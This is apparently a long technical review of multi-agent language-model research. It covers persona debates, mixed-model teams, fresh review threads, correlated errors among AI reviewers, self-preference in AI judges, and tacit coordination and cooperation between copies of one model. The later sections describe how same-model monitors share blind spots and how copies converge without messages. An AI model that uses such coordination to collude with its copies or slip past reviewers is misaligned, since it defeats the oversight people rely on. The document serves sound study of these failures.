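Personas lowered average accuracy from 84.4% to 81.9% (last column of the debate table). Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unusual characters, including a Zen master who communicates in koans, and gave each model the three that differed most. The obvious explanation is that such characters can't work together. Ferreira and colleagues tested this by building teams with different degrees of diversity.

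For each model, Ferreira and colleagues used the model's own internal numbers to turn every persona description into a vector of length 1. They calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of vectors in a trio and took the determinant of the resulting 3 × 3 matrix. The determinant is 1 if the three vectors are at right angles and 0 if two of them are identical, so a higher value means a more diverse trio. They chose 11 of the 19,600 possible trios of the 50 personas for each model, ranging from the least diverse to the most.

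The least diverse trio did worst, the opposite of what we would expect if diversity were the problem. Compared with debate without personas, three nearly identical characters lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA. As the trios became more diverse, accuracy stayed level or rose slightly, by 2.9 points on MMLU. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that using any persona lowers accuracy, an effect they call a "persona tax", and that diversity does not add to the loss. They suggest that playing a character takes up capacity that a small model needs for the question. Similar characters may also push all three threads towards the same error, which a vote can't remove.

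The first half of this conclusion fits Hu and colleagues' accuracy tests on single threads. The second half is less certain, because the ladder changes which characters are in the team as well as how much they differ. The least diverse trios consisted of evaluators who each care about a single measure, and these characters may be poorly suited to answering questions. In Ferreira and colleagues' own data, the harm from individual personas varied by 21 points, and the length of the description explained little of this variation.

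The result may not apply to every team, for two further reasons. First, the loss was smaller for more capable models. With the largest model tested, Llama 4 Scout, the most diverse persona teams beat the matched vote, scoring 87% against 83% on MMLU and 91% against 89% on CommonsenseQA. A gain in one model is weak evidence, but it fits the capacity explanation. Second, the personas had no connection to the task. A role prompt such as "look for cases where the code gives a wrong result" assigns a different piece of work, and Ferreira and colleagues list task-related roles among the things they did not test.

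### What changes when the threads use different models

Sharing a model could limit a team because its threads make the same mistakes. A test would keep the roles and budget fixed and change only the models, but a different model is usually also stronger or weaker. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, surveyed 151 approaches to debate and found that 81.5% used one model for all the agents and 27.8% mixed models, with some doing both. They warn that a mixed team's gains may come from its members' ability instead of the debate.

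Ferreira and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing each mixed team with a vote over nine replies from the same models. Across 80 teams of three models, debate scored 88.4% and the vote 89.4%. Debate trailed most, by 2.7 points, in teams with two copies of a stronger model and one of a weaker one, but the gap disappeared in five-thread teams built from four models. Accuracy depended mainly on how strong the members were, ranging from 93.7% for three strong models to 75.6% for three weak ones.

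Mixing models still helped with shared errors. When most of a team was wrong in the first round, mixed teams corrected the majority 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for same-model teams. On knowledge tests, some teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by 10 points or more, but a plain vote over the same models produced this gain more often than debate did. Using different models therefore helps, but the benefit comes from combining different answers and doesn't require a team conversation.

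Xu and colleagues used AFlow to design workflows that combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. On DROP, the mixed workflow scored 85.5, compared with 83.1 for AFlow's workflow using only GPT-4o mini and 86.8 for its workflow using only Haiku. The mixed workflow scored slightly higher than both on HotpotQA and about three points lower than both on HumanEval. AFlow searched for a new workflow each time, so these differences may come from the workflows as well as the models.

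### Where separate threads did better

Most of the tests so far use short questions, for which all the necessary information fits easily in a single thread. The case for separate threads is stronger on long tasks. Anchan and Sen describe when separate threads should do better. Suppose each step of a task adds k tokens to a single thread's context, and each extra token raises the loss at a step by λ, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the chance of success. The alternative is a chain of fresh threads that do one step each. Every thread after the first starts from a note of s tokens, and each handoff adds a loss of h because the note leaves things out.

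At step t, the single thread's context is k(t − 1) − s tokens longer than a fresh thread's, so its extra loss is λ[k(t − 1) − s]. Adding this up from step 2 to step L and subtracting the cost of the L − 1 handoffs gives the advantage of the chain:

D(L) = (L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs − h)

The chain is better when D(L) is positive, which means L > 2(h + λs)/(λk). In Anchan and Sen's example, an agent works through a ledger of transactions, with k = 400, s = 300, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02. The threshold is 21.5, so a chain of fresh threads is better from 22 transactions onwards. If the model were equally accurate at every length, which is the case Tran and Kiela's theorem describes, λ would be zero, handoffs would only do harm, and one thread would always be at least as good.

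Anchan and Sen then ran the ledger task on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, at its low reasoning setting. They compared one growing conversation with starting a fresh thread every five transactions, each with a note listing the balance, open holds and recent amounts. The single thread's error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% below 2,000 tokens of context to 71% above 36,000. Fresh threads won at all three lengths tested, which were 20, 50 and 100 transactions. The model predicted that they would win from 10 transactions onwards, but no run was short enough to check that threshold.

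All the threads in this experiment had the same job, so the gain came from fresh contexts rather than from roles. By Anchan and Sen's reasoning, a single agent would get the same benefit if it periodically replaced its history with a summary.

*RobotUse* (2026) comes closer to a direct test of role switching. It compares separate subagents with one conversation that does all their work on 40 robot tasks, such as clearing up toys. Both versions used the same model, tools and role instructions, and made about 41 calls per attempt. The single conversation used almost five times as many tokens because the details of every earlier subtask stayed in its context.

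The largest gain is on a task that Jwalapuram and colleagues designed to suit a team. The model gets long tables of share prices and several investors' transactions, and has to work out which investor could reach a given profit first or last. An expert-designed team gives each investor one thread that extracts the relevant prices and another that does the calculations. Ordinary Python code coordinates the threads and chooses the final answer. The table below includes the GPT-5 scores quoted by Anchan and Sen.

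| Task | Rival | Separate threads | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger, 20 transactions | 49% | 64% | Matched per transaction, but the notes doubled the team's output |
| Ledger, 50 transactions | 4% | 18% | Matched per transaction, with two-thirds more output for the team |
| Ledger, 100 transactions | 0% | 10% | Matched per transaction, with almost equal output |
| Robot tasks | 49 of 120 | 54 of 120 | Not matched; the team used a fifth of the tokens |
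| Investors, GPT-5 | 57.0% | 96.5% | Not matched; the team cost 16% more |

Every row compares the team with a single thread, except the last, which compares it with a vote over five answers. The result at 100 transactions is the clearest, because the single thread read ten times as much input as the team and still never reached the right final balance. The difference on the robot tasks could easily be chance, so the evidence there is stronger for the saving in tokens. For the investors, an extra 16% of spending can't plausibly explain a gain of nearly 40 points. But the team also had a human expert's plan and code that made the final comparison without error. A single thread with the same plan and code would have been a closer baseline than a vote.

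Other comparisons suggest that stronger models benefit less from teams. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), a planner and an executor running on the same model did modestly better than one agent with the same tools when the model was weaker, in one case at 43% higher cost. Tran and Kiela tested several generations of Gemini with no limit on thinking. Both the single agent and the sequential team became more accurate as the models improved, and the team never gained a consistent lead.

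*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using the same tools, prompts and computing budget. Compared with a single agent, teams ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, to 70.0% worse on planning, where each step depends on the last. Extra agents tended to lower performance when a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task's problems. A later version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, tested this threshold on two benchmarks of coding and command-line work, where it correctly predicted in 94% of new cases whether a team would help. Kim and colleagues recommend it as a practical guide, not a universal law.

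A team also seems to help little if the model is too weak for the task. On the investor task, the expert-designed team raised GPT-4o's score only from 22.1% to 22.6%. Splitting a task gives each thread less to read, but that doesn't help if the model fails on the short pieces too.

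## Can one thread check the work of another thread of the same model?

A reviewer thread can miss an author thread's mistake for two reasons when both run on the same model. The reviewer's context may include the author's reasoning, which can pull the review towards the same conclusion (anchoring). The two threads also share the same weights, so a blind spot that led to the mistake may also cause the reviewer to overlook it.

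Let a be the finished work, G the conversation that produced it, r the review prompt and P the model's output distribution. A review in the author's own thread draws its findings f from P(f | G, a, r), while a review in a fresh thread draws them from P(f | a, r). The fresh review leaves out G but uses the same model. In the restaurant-bill team, the coder may have argued in an abandoned draft that rounding each share to the nearest cent is accurate enough. A fresh reviewer won't see that argument. But if the model tends to overlook currencies without cents, a fresh reviewer will tend to overlook them too.

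Earlier work gives some support for anchoring. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites a test by Ken Tsui in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output, although they corrected identical errors when the prompt presented them as outside text. The failure rate averaged 64.5%. The weights and the errors were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the context.

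### Thirty artifacts and 150 planted errors

Song tested whether a fresh thread makes a better reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude then planted five errors in each: a wrong fact, a contradiction, a problem that would appear in real use, a passage readers could misunderstand, and an omission. For example, a function for counting working days included Saturdays, and a script credited OpenAI with a protocol Anthropic created.

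Claude reviewed each artifact three times with each of four methods, for a total of 90 reviews per method. A program matched the findings to the planted errors. The score, F1, is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of findings that matched a planted error and recall R is the share of planted errors found.

| Review by Claude | What the context held | F1, March 2026 | F1, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
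| Author's thread | The whole conversation | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Author's thread, second pass | The conversation and the first review | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| New thread with the request | The original request and the artifact | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| New thread, artifact only | The artifact | 28.6% | 28.6% |

In March, Song concluded that a fresh thread, given only the artifact, reviewed it better than the thread that had produced it (p = 0.008). The gap was widest for critical errors, of which the fresh thread found 40% and the original thread found 29%. A second review in the original thread didn't improve on the first, so Song attributed the fresh thread's advantage to its separate context rather than to the extra review.

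In October, Song (2026) audited the records and reanalyzed the results in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. In one of the three runs in the author's thread, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that these findings were unedited model output and dropped the run. This raised the result for the author's thread to 27.1%, 1.5 points below the fresh thread, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.26). The March test had also used only the first run, in which the fresh thread led 37.2% to 25.7%, but the author's thread led 28.6% to 25.0% in the second.

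The fresh thread's remaining lead came from precision. It found 27.1% of the planted errors, slightly fewer than the author's thread (28.3%), but a larger share of its findings matched planted errors. The fresh thread's clear advantage over a second pass in the author's thread did survive the audit, so a developer who wants another review should open a new thread for it.

These figures can't rule out a modest benefit from removing the author's reasoning. The fresh reviewer lacked both the original request and the conversation, so two things changed at once. In the first run, the fresh reviewer wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, which may have lowered its score because the matching program looked for Korean keywords. The program could also credit a finding that pointed to the right line for the wrong reason, and it counted real errors that nobody had planted as false alarms.

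*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found no sign that anchoring also makes an author resist correction. In the study, four older, mid-tier models wrote texts with checkable requirements, such as using only capital letters. When a draft broke a requirement, a program confirmed that a particular edit would fix it. Authors with the drafting conversation still in context rejected 15.3% of these edits, and a different model starting fresh rejected 20.4%. With 85 drafts, the difference could be due to chance, and some of the fresh models were stricter than others. In nearly every rejection, the author named a flaw in the edit, such as spoiling a limerick's rhyme scheme. This suggests that the restaurant-bill coder would usually accept a specific, correct fix, and that finding the fault is the harder part.

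### Adding a second model

Song's October paper also covers 540 reviews by three other models, half with the original request and half without it. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at about 32% either way, but its lead over Claude's fresh thread was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 24.0% with the request and 27.0% without it, no better than Claude reviewing in the author's thread, so using a different model does not guarantee a better review.

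Different models found different errors. Song measured overlap as the number of errors that both reviews found divided by the number that at least one found. Two fresh Claude reviews overlapped by 52.2% on average. Their overlap with other models' reviews was lower, at 46.1% for GPT-5.4 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fresh Claude reviews overlapped by 59.9% with reviews in the author's thread, so changing the context seems to have had little effect on which errors Claude found. The lower overlap between models is limited evidence that they find different errors, because overlap also falls when one reviewer finds fewer errors.

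Because of this difference in coverage, a mixed pair found more. Two fresh Claude reviews matched 64 of the 150 planted errors, or 42.7%. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review, both with only the artifact, matched 85, or 56.7%. This difference was significant, but there are two reasons not to credit it all to the change of model:

- GPT-5.4 matched 64 errors on its own, as many as the two Claude reviews together.
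- Claude's fresh runs varied widely, matching 56, 37 and 29 errors. The pair that reached 64 combined the best run with a much weaker one, which added only eight errors.

GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 artifacts where no call failed, two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair matched 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

The design cannot separate these explanations because Claude wrote every artifact. Suppose a reviewer's detection rate is its skill s, plus a term for how easy the author's errors are to find, minus a penalty δ if the author and reviewer share a model. On Claude's artifacts, GPT-5.4's rate minus Claude's rate is

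s(GPT) − s(Claude) + δ

This is one equation with two unknowns, the difference in skill and the penalty. If GPT-5.4 had also written a set of artifacts, Claude's rate minus GPT-5.4's rate on that set would be s(Claude) − s(GPT) + δ. Adding the two results would cancel the skill terms and leave 2δ. Song recommends this kind of design for future work.

The type of work may also matter. On code, fresh Claude reviews scored highest, at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On tutorials, all six set-ups with other models scored higher than all four with Claude. Song did not test these differences for significance. When Song repeated the comparison of pairs on published error reports from 2024 models, the mixed pair had no detectable advantage.

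### Blind spots in the weights

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected wrong answers from six small open models to questions about medical images, such as what an X-ray shows. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, including its own, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. The analysis allowed for differences in how lenient each model was as a judge and in how easy each model's errors were to accept.

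All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than another model's, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. A model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own. The context was fresh and the author hidden, so anchoring on the author's reasoning can't explain the effect.

Hiding the answer as well didn't help much. When Jin and colleagues had a model solve the question again without the earlier wrong answer, it made the same error or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. Repeated review also corrected few wrong answers. In a five-round loop with feedback, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the answers that began wrong, depending on the dataset, were still wrong at the end but had been approved, and at most 5.9% ended up correct.

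This is the best available evidence that shared weights matter, but it probably overstates the problem for text and code. Checking an answer about an image often means interpreting the image again, while checking the solution to an equation may only require substituting it back in. The models tested are also small, and they accepted wrong answers more often on medical images than on ordinary ones.

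Other models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

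A model reviewing another's work can mark a wrong answer correct because it makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues graded other models against one model's answers and found that these shared mistakes inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company.

Models still often made the same mistakes in 2026. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

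### How correlation changes the odds

Suppose three reviewers each miss a given error with probability m = 0.3. If their misses are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, or about 27 errors in every 1,000.

Anchan and Sen's model of correlated votes also works for reviewers. If ρ is the correlation between any two reviewers' misses, the chance that all n of them miss the error is

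ρm + (1 − ρ)mⁿ

With ρ = 0.3 and three reviewers, this is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.027 = 0.109. Of the 1,000 errors, 109 get through, four times as many as before, although each reviewer is just as good.

| Correlation ρ | Two reviewers all miss | Three reviewers all miss | Nine reviewers all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 2.7% | 0.002% |
| 0.1 | 11.1% | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| 0.3 | 15.3% | 10.9% | 9.0% |
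| 0.6 | 21.6% | 19.1% | 18.0% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

As with votes, adding reviewers can't bring the rate below ρm, which is 9% when ρ is 0.3. Other statistical models give somewhat different figures, because the correlation between pairs doesn't fully determine how often three reviewers fail together. If errors instead range smoothly from easy to hard, following a beta distribution, the same correlation gives 9.5% for three reviewers.

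A correlation of 0.3 between two reviewers' misses is realistic. In Song's mixed pair, Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, about 54 errors would have escaped both models, but 65 did, which gives a correlation of 0.31. Two threads of the same model could well have a higher correlation than these two different models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar problem in a panel of nine models from seven model families. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. With k judges and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

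k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Most of the panel's shortfall remained after adjusting for difficulty, though people may reasonably disagree on some of the 51 items.

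The same formula applies to repeated attempts by one model. In an example from competition mathematics, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent votes. Giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy did not solve the problem, which is discouraging for teams that rely on role prompts to make reviewers independent. Song found some variety when three models audited two software libraries as an attacker, a defender and an architect. Findings overlapped by 22.8% between roles on the same model and by 15.2% between models in the same role, but nobody checked whether the findings were real faults.

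Lower correlation also helps less than one might expect if the reviewers are weak. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each miss 30% of false claims, reducing the correlation between their misses (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of false claims that both miss from 16.6% to 14.5%. If ρ stays at 0.36 and each checker's miss rate falls to 20%, that share falls to 9.8%.

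Gorbett and colleagues saw this reduction in correlation when they paired open models from different families instead of the same family. They used simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activations. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier.

Diversity does help when ability is held constant. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups of models chosen for diversity with other groups of similar capability. The diverse groups' majority votes were wrong less often on all ten benchmarks. On GSM8K the difference was 0.2 answers per 100. It was largest, at 4.3 per 100, on Humanity's Last Exam, where the diverse groups also left more questions unanswered. A developer choosing a second reviewer should therefore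 look first for a strong model, then for one from a different family.

### Do models favour their own work?

A reviewer may also have to choose between its own model's work and someone else's. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question, with the authors' names hidden. To keep a good answer from looking like bias, they compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

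bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for the small model Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the models' names reduced the bias slightly, so the models were probably responding to familiar style or standards rather than the author's identity. Doctors had not yet finished checking the answers, so the study can't show which rankings were right.

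For code, a model's preference for its own work may mostly be a preference for surface features. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's more than 60% of the time. When only one of two solutions had built-in documentation, Claude chose the documented one 84% of the time. Once the researchers put the code into a uniform style, no model significantly preferred its own.

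Ranking bias is less of a concern when every draft comes from the same model. The bigger danger is that the reviewer approves weak work, and a model can rank its own answers highly without scoring them generously. Ansari and colleagues also compared scores on a five-point scale. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did but scored them 0.75 points lower. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own 0.67 points higher. Whether a reviewer is too lenient with its own model's work therefore depends on the model, and developers can measure this by planting known errors in the drafts.

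### Checks that work with any model

The most reliable help comes from evidence that the model doesn't generate. For example, a program can divide thousands of random bills and check that the shares always add up to the total. The result doesn't depend on whether the reviewer shares the coder's blind spot, but the choice of tests still can. If the same model writes the tests and leaves out yen, they may all pass even if the code mishandles yen. Tests based on the user's request or on a known rule, such as that the shares must add up to the total, reduce this risk.

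Tools can also filter out false complaints. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites an experiment in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs, verified by simulation. All but one model missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Reviewers can thus miss few concrete faults and still reject correct work. An orchestrator can require the reviewer to supply an input on which the code fails, and run the code on that input before sending the complaint to the coder.

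When no program can check an answer, asking the checking thread a narrower question may help. Jin and colleagues had the model answer an image question again without the first answer in its context. If the two answers differed, the model identified a visible detail that would distinguish them. A fresh thread then reported that detail without seeing either answer, and the method used that report to decide whether to keep the original answer. In a trial, this caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. It helped more than it harmed, but it can't catch a mistake the model makes both times, because the check runs only when the two answers differ.

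Another option is to ask about a claim and its opposite in separate threads. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of claiming that 61 is smaller than 72 in one thread and that it is larger in the other. A reviewer that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so the check can reveal an error even when nobody knows the correct answer. However, it reveals nothing if the reviewer accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

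Withholding information from the reviewer can help, depending on what is withheld. Song found that leaving out the original request raised the two Gemini models' scores by 2.2 and 3.0 points and made almost no difference to GPT-5.4's. Song did not test these changes for significance, and the weaker Gemini model's gain shrank to 0.9 points when failed calls counted as reviews with no findings. The restaurant-bill reviewer needs the request to catch the missing yen, so it makes more sense to withhold the coder's arguments and any earlier verdict.

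## How do threads of one model reach the same choice, or different ones?

The similarity that can make a reviewer miss a coder's mistake can also help threads work together. It helps two threads make the same choice without exchanging messages, because the same option seems obvious to both, but it also leads them to the same option when they need to choose different ones.

### Focal points

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people coordinate without talking. Suppose two people win a prize if both say heads or both say tails. The payoffs favour neither answer, but people usually win by saying heads, because it comes to mind first and each expects the other to choose it too. An option that stands out like this is called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each choose a number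 from 1 to 100 and win only if they match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, yet people often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

Threads of one model have an advantage here, because the same weights give the same probabilities for the same prompt. Suppose two threads each pick one of four files, choosing the model's favourite with probability 0.7 and each other file with probability 0.1. If they sample independently, they match with probability

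0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52

In general, if the threads choose option i with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, they match with probability Σ pᵢqᵢ. The table compares four cases.

| How the two threads choose | Same file | Different files |
|---|---|---|
| Both always take the favourite | 100% | 0% |
| Both take the same favourite with probability 0.7 | 52% | 48% |
| Both choose uniformly at random | 25% | 75% |
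| Each takes a different favourite with probability 0.7 | 16% | 84% |

Threads that share a favourite option are twice as likely to make the same choice as threads that choose at random, but they are also much more likely to collide when they should choose differently. Giving each thread a different favourite separates their choices better than choosing at random.

### How often two copies give the same answer

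Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured this match probability for 16 models and 301 people. They set 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. Some prompts asked only for a valid answer, some promised a reward for matching another participant's answer, and others promised a reward for giving a different one. Each model answered every version of each task 50 times in separate threads.

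| Who is paired | No incentive | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies of one model were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. The models changed their usual answers in order to match. The number 1 made up 5.8% of their answers when they had no incentive to match and 78.8% when they did. However, only the prompts with an incentive included an instruction to think thoroughly. When the researchers added this instruction to the prompt without an incentive, agreement among the 14 models they could still test fell from 57% to 45%. The table therefore probably understates how much the models adjusted to match and overstates how much they adjusted to differ.

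Models varied widely. When copies were rewarded for choosing differently, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 made the same choice 11% of the time, and two copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93% of the time. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 matched less often when matching was rewarded (79%) than when it wasn't (89%), perhaps because longer reasoning produced more options. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

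When the game rewarded different answers, the models' written reasoning was mostly about finding an obscure answer. This sensible strategy can fail because two copies that reason alike can arrive at the same obscure answer. Telling the models that the other player was an identical copy helped in both games, but only by about two percentage points.

### Comparing models with people

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Depending on the instructions, respondents pick from a short list of options, guess what a partner will pick, or try to coordinate with the partner. The score is the match probability multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1 and the four-file example scores 4 × 0.52 = 2.08. The table gives average scores for people and for two groups of closely related models.

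| Group | Amsterdam, pick | Amsterdam, coordinate | Nottingham, pick | Nottingham, coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama 70B models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen 72B models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

In Nottingham, people coordinated clearly better than a pool of seven models from three families. The gap mostly disappears in the averages for models within a single family, although the paper's text still describes people as ahead there.

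Where the models failed, they treated different answers as obvious than people did. One question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People trying to coordinate mostly chose money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

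More reasoning didn't improve coordination. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then took the first option on the list, which varied because the researchers had shuffled the lists. Showing all threads the options in the same order should therefore help them converge. Shared context also raised the coordination score, to 2.66 for Llama and 2.31 for Qwen, when the prompt told the models that they and their partner were from Nottingham.

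In a second game, two players see discs on a board and each decides which player should get each disc. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disc's value; otherwise, both lose 20% of it. An obvious rule is to give each disc to the nearer player. Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss-120B with choices recorded from people and found that it played much like a program following this rule. The two players' combined payoff was 60.8 when one player was the model, 65.6 when one was the program and 51.5 when both were people.

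In a third task, the model had to predict where missing hikers were found, using maps from 65 real searches. Prompts about landmarks and likely routes reduced the average error by at most 11 metres. For the 36 hikers GPT-5.5 classified as ending up near an obvious feature, the best prompt reduced the average error by 170 metres, from 2,580. That gain is small, and GPT-5.5 had access to the true locations when it classified the cases.

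### How groups settle on a convention

With repeated contact, threads can develop a focal point that they didn't start with. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with the naming game:

1. A program creates 24 threads of one model and gives them a list of ten letters to use as names.
2. It picks two threads at random, and each chooses a name without seeing the other's choice.
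3. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't.
4. Each thread's prompt includes a record of its last five meetings. The prompt doesn't mention a wider group.

With each of the four models (three versions of Llama, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), all the threads came to use the same name. With three of the models, this happened within about 15 rounds of 24 meetings each. Groups of 200 threads also reached agreement.

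Some names won much more often than others, even when single threads had no detectable preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this effect in Llama 3.1 70B, using only the names Q and M. With an empty history, a thread chose M 50.8% of the time. After one meeting, it nearly always repeated its name if the names had matched and switched if they hadn't, so M's overall share stayed close to half.

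The bias appeared in the third meeting. A thread that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 84.8% of the time, while a thread that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45.1% of the time. These figures would be equal if the model treated the two names alike. Across the likely histories, the share of M rose to 56.3%, and further meetings reinforced the bias because M was now more likely to produce a match.

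Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, questioned whether these conventions were emergent. They showed that many models recognise the set-up as a coordination game and can state that repeating a successful choice is best, so the threads may just be reproducing what the model learned from published research. They also argued that the program's rules favoured a name once it had produced a match.

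Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models they questioned assumed a single partner. If each thread had kept its first successful name, as the models recommended, different pairs would have kept different names and the group would not have agreed. They also pointed out that recognising the game doesn't explain why the group favours M over Q. They seem right about the bias, which is the more surprising result. Someone running a team has little reason to care whether the tendency to agree comes from training data, since the team will settle on a convention either way.

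Group size also affects which convention a group adopts. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated groups using choice probabilities taken from four models. One thread of Llama 3.1 slightly preferred "straight" to "gay" as a name, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With GPT-4o and the names "White" and "African", the share of groups that chose "African" rose from 62.6% to 100% as the groups grew. Testing a single thread doesn't reliably predict what a group of its copies will choose.

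A few threads that always use the other name can overturn a convention. When Flint Ashery and colleagues added such threads, the share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and each choice was a single word, so conventions in real projects, such as how to lay out a file, may behave differently.

### Telling threads how similar they are

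So far the threads have shared a goal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player tries to maximise its own score. Each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the other 0. A player who takes the other's choice as fixed should defect, because defecting scores one point more whatever the other does. But if the players are copies that will choose alike, they can only score 2 each or 1 each, which favours cooperation.

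Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, turned this into a model with a similarity b, the probability that the other player changes its choice if you change yours. Starting from mutual cooperation, defecting pays

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

Let b be the probability that your copy switches its choice when you switch yours. If b is above 1/2, switching from mutual cooperation to defection lowers your expected payoff from 2 to 3 − 2b, and switching from mutual defection to cooperation raises it from 1 to 2b. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable and mutual defection isn't. Supporters of evidential decision theory accept this argument because your choice is evidence about your copy's choice, while supporters of causal decision theory reject it because your choice doesn't cause your copy's.

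Kundu and colleagues told nine models that their similarity to the other player was between 0% and 100%, in steps of 10%, and sampled ten decisions at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From never to always, with a sharp switch |
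| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, Qwen 3.5 27B | From never to always |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Up to 70% at a similarity of 80%, then back to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, rising slowly |

The six models in the first two rows reached full cooperation at a similarity of 60% to 80%. Their reasoning was mostly about their own payoff, so the similarity score seems to have changed which choice looked profitable, without making the models more generous. GPT 5.4 mini's reasoning tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, even at 100% similarity.

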